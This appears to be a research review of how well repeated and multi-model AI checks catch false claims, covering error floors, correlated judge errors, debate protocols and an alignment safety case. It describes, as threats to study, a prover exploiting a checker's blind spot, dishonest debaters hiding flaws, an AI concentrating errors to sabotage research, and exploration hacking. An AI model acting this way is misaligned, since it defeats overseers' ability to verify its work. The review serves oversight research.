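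Others reject this reasoning for the worst outcomes. *R-BED* holds that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) observes that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, yet nearly all machine learning theory assumes that the learner can recover from any error.

The case for adding checks is strong if s is a proven bound and every check uses fresh randomness, because the overseer can then make the error as small as it wants with little extra work. The case is much weaker if s is an estimate. For this reason, *We Fixed the Scorer First* does not permit irreversible actions on the basis of a low measured error rate. The system's own family of models produces the measurement, and the system could improve its score by discarding doubtful claims without behaving any better.

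The number of bad actions needed to cause serious harm also matters. Suppose an AI takes 100 actions, each of which is bad with probability 3.1%, independently of the others. If a single bad action is enough to cause serious harm, the probability of serious harm is 96%. If it takes 15, the probability is less than one in a million.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning for an AI that does research in an isolated data centre. It argues that sabotaging the research would take several bad actions, and that an AI with a low error rate would be unlikely to take enough of them in one run. The argument fails if one action can cause a catastrophe, or if the AI can coordinate its errors across runs, since small errors that are harmless in each run could then add up.

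Acceptable error rates can therefore differ between two uses of the same model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a separate "failure budget" for each use, such as deciding on loans or searching a company's documents. Each budget caps the number of failures per 1,000 requests, with serious failures counting for more. But a critical failure counts only six times as much as a minor one, which seems far too little if the critical failure is irreversible.

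Stricter checking can also make the overseer reject more true claims. With c = 0.9, five checks under the all-accept rule reject 41% of true claims. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, the overseer rejects about 194 false claims and 328 true ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

Someone then has to sort out the rejected claims. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI to check work in economic theory, reports false alarms over differences in convention and demands for needless generality. A person had to go through them and could make further mistakes. Small differences in accuracy can greatly change this workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

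If the overseer requires only four passes out of five, it rejects about 65 true claims instead of 328, but it accepts about 38 false ones instead of 6. This rule is better than requiring all five passes as long as accepting a false claim is less than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

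## When repeated checks share the same mistakes

Repetition works because each run is a new chance to catch a false claim. In the ball test, that chance comes from a coin flip the prover cannot predict. Rereading an argument does not guarantee a new chance to catch an error. If a reviewer wrongly believes a lemma, a proof that relies on it will pass however often the reviewer rereads it.

An AI model may give different verdicts on the same proof because it generates its answers partly at random. But nothing ensures that it will reject a false claim in a reasonable share of runs, and it may accept some false claims nearly every time.

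### The error floor

Suppose a share b of false claims always passes, and the rest pass each check with probability s, independently. After k checks, the share of false claims that have passed every time is

b + (1 − b)s^k

More checks shrink the second term but not the first, so b is the error floor. With b = 0.05 and s = 0.45, a single check passes 47.75% of false claims. An overseer who knew only this figure and assumed the checks were independent would expect a fraction 0.4775^k of false claims to pass all k checks.

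| Checks | False claims that pass | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 22.8% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.4 in a million |

After five checks, about three-quarters of the remaining false claims are ones that no further check will catch.

The 5% is an average over false claims, but soundness has to hold for every one. The checker always accepts false claims in its blind spot, so the soundness error is 1. Suppose one claim in five is false. If the prover cannot tell which false claims always pass, about 1.2% of the claims accepted after twenty checks are false. If it can find the blind spot and takes all its false claims from there, 20% of the accepted claims are false. This is a realistic concern for AI judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, describes experiments in which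 people looking for weaknesses got some judges to accept worthless answers most of the time.

Real checkers probably do not divide false claims so neatly. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives each false claim its own probability of passing a check. False claims that pass the early checks tend to have high probabilities, so later checks catch a smaller share of those that remain. In one of Han's examples, false claims pass the first check 30% of the time on average. Those that pass it then pass the second 51% of the time, and those that pass the first nine pass the tenth 86% of the time. If half of all claims are false, 1.8% of those accepted after ten checks are false, compared with six in a million if the checks were independent.

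True claims can also differ in how easily they pass. In another of Han's examples, true claims pass a check 67% of the time on average, but few pass almost every time. The share of accepted claims that are true rises to 79% with five checks, then falls to 62% with twenty, because the later checks remove true claims faster than they remove the remaining false ones. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

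*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds human error into the theory of interactive proofs. Each passed check multiplies a running measure of evidence by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the probability that the check, as the person carries it out, passes a false claim. If the person accepts a claim only once the evidence reaches 1/δ, they accept a false one with probability at most δ. This bound holds however the AI adapts its answers, but the person has to know a valid q. For a claim in the person's blind spot, q is 1 and a passed check adds no evidence.

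### Five passes in a row

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had AI models write and check proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A model writes a proof, the same model looks for errors under different instructions, and the proof goes back for revision. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes five checks. It solved five of the six problems with each of three models.

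Huang and Yang wrote that the checker seldom missed critical errors, and that running it a few more times "would very likely catch" any it missed. They based this on experience and did not measure the error rates.

Later results were less encouraging. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Luong and colleagues on 30 difficult problems, with up to 100 attempts at each. For 28 of them, the pipeline produced a proof that passed five checks, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. In a single run by Dang and colleagues, the pipeline accepted 15 proofs, and an automatic grader with access to reference solutions judged 14 of them correct. The run did not finish the other 15 problems. Part of the difference may come from the number of attempts, since retries give false proofs more chances to pass.

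*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* showed in 2024 that an imperfect checker limits the accuracy that retries can reach. The limit was lower for weaker models because a larger share of their wrong programs passed the tests, so no number of retries could make them as accurate as a single attempt by a strong enough model.

The one false proof in Dang and colleagues' run stated that it was incomplete. The checker seems to have confirmed the partial results without checking whether they solved the problem. It accepted the same proof in only six of 20 fresh checks, and never accepted it after the researchers deleted the statement that it was incomplete.

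The checker could therefore catch this error on some runs. A proof that passes 30% of the time would pass five independent checks about once in 400 attempts. But the pipeline checks many drafts and stops at the first that passes five times, so it selects for proofs that pass by chance. A few fresh checks after the pipeline has finished would probably catch such an error. They would not help with a flawed proof that the checker accepts every time.

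### Rejecting a proof on one reported error

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the all-accept rule on contest proofs that experts had graded. They call it pessimistic verification because a single reported error is enough to reject a proof. A majority vote over repeated checks hardly improved on one check, since most checks tend to miss a subtle error. The all-accept rule's results kept improving as they added checks.

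They also tried a version that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. On 1,000 proofs, this reduced the share of flawed proofs that the model GPT-5-mini accepted from about 34% to 18%. The share of sound proofs it rejected rose from 8% to 15%.

False rejections cluster too. On a sample of 300 proofs, GPT-5-mini rejected 7.7% of the sound ones in a single check. If twelve checks erred independently, at least one would reject 62% of the sound proofs. For twelve checks, Huang and colleagues report a score of 0.87, the harmonic mean of the shares of sound proofs accepted and flawed proofs rejected. A score that high is possible only if the model rejected at most 24% of the sound proofs, so it must have repeatedly rejected the same ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) found stronger clustering in programs that AI models write to check other AI systems'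 work. Between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected everything they checked on a task.

Some of the rejections counted as false were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected although the experts had marked them as sound. Ten of the proofs contained critical errors that the experts had missed, six had minor errors, and GPT-5-mini's objections to the other four were nonsense. The 15% figure therefore probably overstates how often GPT-5-mini rejects sound proofs. For a weaker model, however, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

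Research papers are harder to check than contest proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. The combined reports from eight runs on each paper still missed about 40% of the known errors. They also included several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones, though some of these may be real.

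A smaller test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. The stronger model GPT-5.5 found 54% of them in one reading of each whole proof, and further readings added almost nothing. When it checked the parts of each proof separately, it found 66% in one run and 71% after several. The gain from 66% to 71% is about one error.

### Different models often make the same mistake

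An overseer could try to avoid shared mistakes by asking several different AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that 100 people chose most often counted as correct.

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. On 29 of these, they all gave the same wrong answer. As a result, 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

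Kohli measures the loss with a formula from survey sampling. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel is worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Here ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges the overseer adds, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for any panel of equally accurate judges whose errors all have the same positive correlation.

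Ambiguous questions do not fully explain the result. On questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes, and on a different task with definite answers they were equivalent to 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

People did better in Kohli's data, where ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the set of questions. But the comparison favours people, because their majority answer was always counted as correct. It also treats the annotators as interchangeable.

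Similar results have come from other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 cases that one grading model had confidently misjudged. Other AI judges repeated the mistake in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from their general tendencies.

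*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. In some cases the models agreed because the official answer was wrong, so a shared "error" can also point to a flaw in the test. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer.

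Shared mistakes are especially worrying when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so most of the wrong verdicts were false acceptances. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested a grader built on OpenAI's model o3. The grader misgraded 28.9% of o3's proofs, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of those by two other models. This may reflect a shared blind spot, although o3's proofs may also have been harder to grade.

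### How well the remedies work

Using a checker from a different company seems to help only a little. In Kohli's experiment, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends directly measuring how far the checker's errors overlap with those of the model it checks, and giving the checker evidence that the first model did not use. Even very different models may agree on a false answer if both rely on the same outdated document.

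Better evidence supports asking different questions. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, used an AI agent to search for instructions that would help the small model GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. One set of instructions has the model look for a counterexample to every lemma. Another has it try to repair each proof and reject any that needs repair. The model found 108 of the errors with the strictest set and all but three across twelve sets.

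That result is optimistic, because the search used the same 140 proofs. With the same instructions, another small model found only 90 of the errors. Rejecting a proof whenever any of the twelve checks reports an error would also reject many sound proofs, since some of the instructions alone lead to sound proofs being rejected more than a third of the time.

Naik and colleagues therefore built a second checker that makes twelve calls with eight different sets of instructions and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On 1,000 proofs, including some used to design it, this checker accepted 14% of the flawed ones and rejected 14% of the sound ones. It was more accurate than either twelve calls with the best single set of instructions or one call with all the instructions combined. But using a better checker can help more than adding checks. A single call to the stronger model GPT-5.2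 accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs, though it rejected at least as many sound ones.

Checking separate steps also helps. In Huang and colleagues' tests, checking progressively smaller parts was nearly as accurate as checking the whole proof twelve times (0.85 against 0.87), at about a fifth of the cost. Barkallah and colleagues go further by having a model rewrite the proof as a series of small modules, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, which the checker then reviews one at a time. In one case, a proof had shown that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but later assumed that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The mistake was easy to spot once the two statements were side by side. But rewriting can also introduce mistakes, and even a faithful rewrite doesn't correct whatever the checker wrongly treats as true.

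Dang and colleagues take each doubtful lemma out of the surrounding proof and have fresh copies of the model try to prove both the lemma and its negation. With the same amount of computation, their system scored 55% on difficult problems with this step and 34% without it. The comparison shows that the step helps solve problems, but does not directly measure false acceptances.

Dang and colleagues also tested whether the surrounding proof misleads the model. Given 73 lemmas in isolation, the model settled 30. When it also saw the original problem and earlier proof attempts, it settled 25. They emphasise that 20 of the 30 lemmas settled in isolation then failed, but 15 that had failed in isolation succeeded, so much of the change may be chance. They did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have had the same effect.

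Formal proof checking is the most reliable remedy. Lean, for example, does not accept a gap just because it looks plausible. Running it again adds almost nothing, because it gives the same result each time. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the claim the overseer cares about, so the overseer has to check only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. If one AI translates the claim into Lean and another confirms the translation, both may make the same mistake, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Formal checking does not help with claims that have no precise formal statement, such as whether a plan is wise.

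### Estimating the floor with planted errors

An overseer can estimate the error floor by planting claims it knows to be false among the others and counting how many pass every check. Suppose it plants 200 false claims and ten of them pass all 20 checks. If the checker catches ordinary false claims about half the time, almost none of those would pass all 20, so the estimated floor is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. With only five checks per claim, about a quarter of the survivors in the earlier example would have passed by chance.

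Han shows that two checks per claim are enough to estimate how strongly a checker's verdicts on false claims are correlated. A small correlation doesn't guarantee that more checks will keep reducing the error, so Han's suggestion that they are an efficient way to gain reliability in this case can mislead. With b = 0.05 and s = 0.45, the correlation is only about 0.06, but after ten checks nearly all the remaining error comes from the floor.

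Measuring the floor itself requires many more checks. Han simulated one checker that always accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts those same claims 97% of the time. With five checks per claim, the results look almost the same, because a claim that passes 97% of the time passes all five checks 86% of the time. With 50 checks, it passes them all only 22% of the time, so the difference is clear. An overseer who plans to run only five checks can mostly ignore the difference, since both kinds of claim will usually get through.

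Planted errors may be easier to catch than an AI's own, in which case the estimate will be too low. Han cites a 2025 study by Ken Tsui in which 14 models missed 64.5% of their own errors on average, but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one grading model accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers, while another accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. The models and tests differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

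Barkallah and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, using the same model and eight runs in both settings. Their method missed about 10% of the errors in AI-written contest proofs but about 40% of those in research papers. An overseer who had measured the floor on contest proofs would have badly underestimated it for research papers. Han therefore recommends testing the checker on real errors made by the AI under review. The overseer can collect these from the AI's past work, for example when a formal proof attempt or a failed experiment exposes a mistake.

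Even this sample leaves out undiscovered errors. If the overseer and the checker share a false belief, the overseer will label claims that depend on it as true and will never plant them as false ones. The research papers' authors eventually noticed the errors in the sample, so those errors may have been easier to find than the ones that remain.

Tests with planted errors also measure only an average detection rate, so they cannot rule out that a prover could find the blind spot by searching for it. The overseer can ask a separate team or AI to search for false claims that pass. If they find one that passes every time, this shows that the soundness error is close to 1. A failed search is weaker evidence that the error is low, because the real prover may search longer or know the checker better.

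## Error bounds in protocols designed for AI provers

An overseer who plants errors learns only how a checker did on one set of claims. A protocol with a proven soundness error would give a stronger guarantee, and researchers have designed several for AI provers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes between guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy and those that limit an average error over tasks. The protocols also differ in whether they depend on the reliability of a hand-written verifier, the data that trains a verifier, or a second AI.

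### Models that prove their own answers

A student using a language model that scores 90% on an algebra benchmark still can't tell whether its answer to a particular question is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer questions and prove each answer to a verifier. The verifier is a program that a person writes for one kind of problem, with a proven soundness error s. Like any soundness error, s applies to every question and every prover, even one that has read the program. The verifier also has perfect completeness, but only with an ideal prover.

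The trained model has an average-case guarantee instead. Its verifiability, β, is the probability that it convinces the verifier on a question drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If the soundness error is s, the model gives a wrong answer and still convinces the verifier with probability at most s, so it answers correctly with probability at least β − s. For example, if β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, the model answers correctly with probability at least 0.95.

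In their experiment, a small model had to find the greatest common divisor g of two numbers x and y up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of integers a and b for which ax + by = g. If g divides both x and y and this equation holds, g must be the greatest common divisor, because every common divisor of x and y also divides ax + by. The check uses no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer, so s = 0 and repeating it has no effect.

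| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practice against the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Since s = 0, the verifier errs only by rejecting correct answers. The second model failed to prove about 39% of its correct answers, and the last failed to prove about 3%. A model that fails to prove a correct answer might succeed if asked again.

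Training a prover against the verifier cannot weaken the soundness bound, because the bound holds for every prover. Amit and colleagues regard the now common training of language models on automatically checkable rewards as an implementation of their method. But the guarantee does not apply if the check has no proven bound on its soundness error, as with an ordinary set of program tests. Their method also needs a separate verifier, and so far a separate model, for each kind of problem.

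### Verifiers that have to learn

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, replace the hand-written verifier with a neural network. They call a proof system valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1, or equivalently if the gap is positive. Their main theorem is about a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then plays its best response. The verifier's loss is the sum of its worst error on any true claim and its worst error on any false one. They prove that if the problem has a valid proof system, the approximately optimal outcomes of this game are exactly the valid systems.

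Training does not directly solve this game, because it usually minimises an average error over a limited set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error also implies a low worst-case error, but note that the conditions do not always hold. Another option is to train an adversary that searches for claims the verifier gets wrong.

They tested several protocols on programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, both long since superseded. Letting the verifier question one or two provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. To estimate worst-case performance, they ran each test program ten times and counted the programs the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number, and the two-prover protocol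 reduced it the most.

Ten wrong verdicts in ten runs imply, at 95% confidence, an error rate above 74% on that program. A majority vote over more runs would make a wrong verdict even more likely. The problem may also be worse than this count suggests, because a better prover could mislead the verifier on other programs. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method as a safety guarantee, and note that the training partly rewards the prover for misleading the verifier.

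A learned verifier can have a soundness error of zero under strong assumptions. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) assumes a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The method discards every candidate that misclassifies a training example, and accepts an argument only if all the rest accept it. The perfect verifier is never discarded, so no faulty argument can pass.

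The remaining error is a completeness error, averaged over problems, and the number of examples needed to reduce it grows in proportion to the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, reducing the error to 1% takes on the order of 100,000 examples. A neural network has far more than 1,000 possible settings, and perhaps none of them is perfect.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates finding an answer from proving it. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model learns only to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

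### Debate before a limited judge

Some claims depend on human judgement, such as whether every passage of a long contract is acceptable. Nobody can write a program that settles them, and a person may take too long to read everything. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI looks for flaws in the first AI's argument and a person judges the dispute.

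*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, shows that a fixed number of human judgements can be enough for a task of any length. The first AI writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The second AI disputes a step, and the judge examines only that step. The honest AI needs little more computation than solving the problem takes.

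Random checks would usually miss a single false step in a long argument, but if an opposing AI can find that step, one judgement is enough to catch the error. Soundness therefore depends on the opponent, and a false argument can pass if both AIs are dishonest or the opponent cannot find the flaw.

The judge's mistakes add to both completeness error and soundness error. If the outcome depends on one judgement that is randomly wrong 10% of the time, the honest side loses 10% of debates, whether the original claim is true or false. A majority vote of five judges who err independently reduces this to 0.9%. But if the judges share a bias, voting reinforces it, and a dishonest AI can steer the argument towards that bias.

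Reasonable people disagree on some questions, so the judgement is a probability. The 2023 paper extends its results to this case, with a main theorem verified in Lean. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent judgements are enough to estimate such a probability to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. This number depends on the precision required and does not depend on the length of the argument.

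Writing out every step can take a lot of computation. In recursive debate, the first AI divides its claim into parts, the second disputes one part, and they continue until the remaining question is small enough for the judge to decide. But the first AI can hide a flaw that neither AI can find. For example, it might claim that a product of two huge primes is prime, and divide this into claims that each of many intervals contains no factor. Both AIs can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but finding the false subclaim would require factoring the number.

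### Prover–estimator debate

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the second AI does not have to find the flaw. In each round:

1. The prover divides the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that they are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and predicts whether it is too high or too low.
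4. That subclaim becomes the next claim.

After d rounds, a human judges one small claim. The prover earns a reward whenever it correctly predicts the direction of an inconsistency between the estimator's probabilities in successive rounds, or between the estimator's last probability and the human judgement. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round.

The number ρ measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. In a deduction that needs all q of its steps, ρ equals q.

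The theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if the prover can answer every subclaim and its subdivisions are stable, meaning that they meet the limit ρ, an honest prover's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Each condition may fail on a small fraction of questions.
- Soundness: for every prover strategy, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to a/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here a is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computation.

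To see why honesty increases the prover's payoff, suppose there is one round before the human judgement, ρ = 4, and the estimator's first probability is wrong by 0.4. This initially lowers the honest prover's payoff by 0.4/16 = 0.025. If the estimator's largest error on the subclaims is e, its subclaim probabilities can support a conclusion that is wrong by at most 4e. The inconsistency raises the prover's payoff by at least (0.4 − 4e)/4 = 0.1 − e, and the human judgement adds another e. The prover therefore gains at least 0.075 overall, whatever e is.

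A dishonest prover gains little by hiding a flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points.

The theorem bounds payoffs, not the probability of accepting a claim, so it does not provide a c and an s for the verdict on a single answer. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/256, or 0.0039, while one that is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.0035 + η. Repeating debates helps the overseer estimate the average payoff and so judge whether training has worked, but it does not make the answer to any particular question reliable.

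Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal appears after about ρ^d debates, or 64 in this example. If the estimator picked one of ten subclaims at random in each round of an ordinary recursive debate, the signal would take about 1,000 debates to appear. But measuring a difference of 0.0004 could take millions of debates if individual payoffs vary widely, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

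They also show that if their assumptions hold, the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly when both AIs play close to optimally. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, however, each assumption may fail on at most one question in 25,600. The protocol saves nothing on a deduction in which every step matters, because ρ^d is then as large as the full argument. They suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

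Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The July 2026 version defines stability using each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong instead of its probability given the other subclaims. The protocol may reject a true argument that is unstable, so instability harms completeness but not soundness.

Beth Barnes, who described the problem of hidden flaws in 2020, commented on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She praised the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether such flaws are a problem for methods that divide questions into parts. The paper itself claims only to mitigate the problem.

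The proof also constructs the estimator from the true answers, which nobody has during training. The estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, and for ten subclaims this is about a billion. The first attempt to train language models with the full protocol, on multiple-choice questions about long texts, failed for reasons beyond insufficient scale.

The theorem assumes that the human judgement is correct. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the error can quadruple at each of the three levels, so if judges are wrong about 0.1% of the smallest claims, the conclusion could be wrong up to 6.4% of the time. Irving points out that systematic human bias could make even the full, undivided argument unsafe, even if training for debate added no errors.

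### Doing without the second AI

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. They use a single prover for tasks that depend on many human judgements. This approach cannot work for every such task, because the verifier has to check every judgement if the result depends on all of them. They therefore assume that the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the judgements change.

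In the simplest protocol, the prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers and proves that they lead to the claimed result. The verifier then picks entries at random and asks a human the same questions. To change the result, the prover has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the list. With ε = 1%, 459 checks reduce the probability of finding no false answer to at most 1%, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million.

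This protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Another version is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, and running σ copies in parallel reduces its soundness error to 2^−σ. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs σ/ε human judgements, multiplied by the number of stages if some questions depend on earlier answers. Both versions have perfect completeness.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. Asking several people and taking a majority vote can make a task more robust. But the paper's theorem assumes that the same question always gets the same answer. If the human disagrees with an honest prover's list on 1% of entries, the prover passes all 459 checks only about 1% of the time. The verifier would then need a threshold rule and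 a task that tolerates more errors than the human makes.

| Protocol | Scope of the soundness guarantee | Human judgements | What repetition improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-proving models | Every question and prover | None | Soundness error, if above zero |
| Neural interactive proofs | None proven for the trained verifier | Labels for training | Random errors only |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Every false argument, with a capable honest opponent | A fixed number | Random errors by the judge |
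| Prover–estimator debate | Average payoff over questions | One per debate | The estimate of that average |
| Single prover with a robust task | Every such task, against limited or unlimited provers | About 1/ε per stage and copy | Soundness error |

### From an average error to a deployment claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, considers an AI that works on a research question for perhaps 12 hours in an isolated data centre and then sends out a paper. The developer resets the data centre before the next question. The argument has four parts:

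1. Training has brought both AIs close to optimal play in the debate game.
2. With such play, the AI errs on at most a fraction ε′ of its answers and actions.
3. Continued training keeps this fraction below a slightly larger limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An AI with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

To support the third part, the developer uses debate to evaluate every action and regularly retrains the AI on the results. The final paper gets a stricter check, and people use it only if it passes all n debates. This all-accept rule does not help if the paper exploits a flaw that every debate misses.

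The fourth part assumes that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, even if every error does as much harm as possible. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε = 1% and Z = 30. If errors are independent, the probability of 30 or more errors is below one in a million. But a limit on the average error does not imply independence. An AI could take 30 bad actions in a third of its runs and none in the others, and still average ten per run. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that the AI cannot concentrate them.

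They also give a formula for the total loss compared with an aligned system. Let L be the largest loss from one action, u the number of actions between updates, and T the total number of actions. The loss is then at most on the order of

L·u·√T + L·ε′·T

The first term covers errors that retraining corrects, and the second covers errors that debate leaves in place. With 100 times as many actions, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. If a single action can destroy everything of value, L is as large as the total value at stake, and the formula gives no useful bound. Retraining then comes too late, and an AI that behaved well only while errors were correctable would not reveal itself beforehand. The sketch therefore covers only settings where no single error is catastrophic.

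Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques support a strong argument of this kind. One major gap is exploration hacking, where an AI avoids successful strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. They suggest several ways to detect this but do not know how to rule it out. Another problem is that a prover might define the same word differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of them would miss this. Some other debate protocols use cross-examination to expose such inconsistencies, and Buhl and colleagues hope to combine it with prover–estimator debate.

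*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases often justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly meets this objection because it includes the training method and continued retraining, but it assumes a setting in which errors are tolerable.

Buhl and colleagues respond to the concern about limited scope by arguing that some important work, such as using early advanced AI for alignment research, may still fit these conditions. For more dangerous settings, they propose generating many possible actions and debating them before the AI carries one out. This could prevent some errors that retraining would catch too late, but they acknowledge it would not be enough on its own when a single error can be catastrophic.
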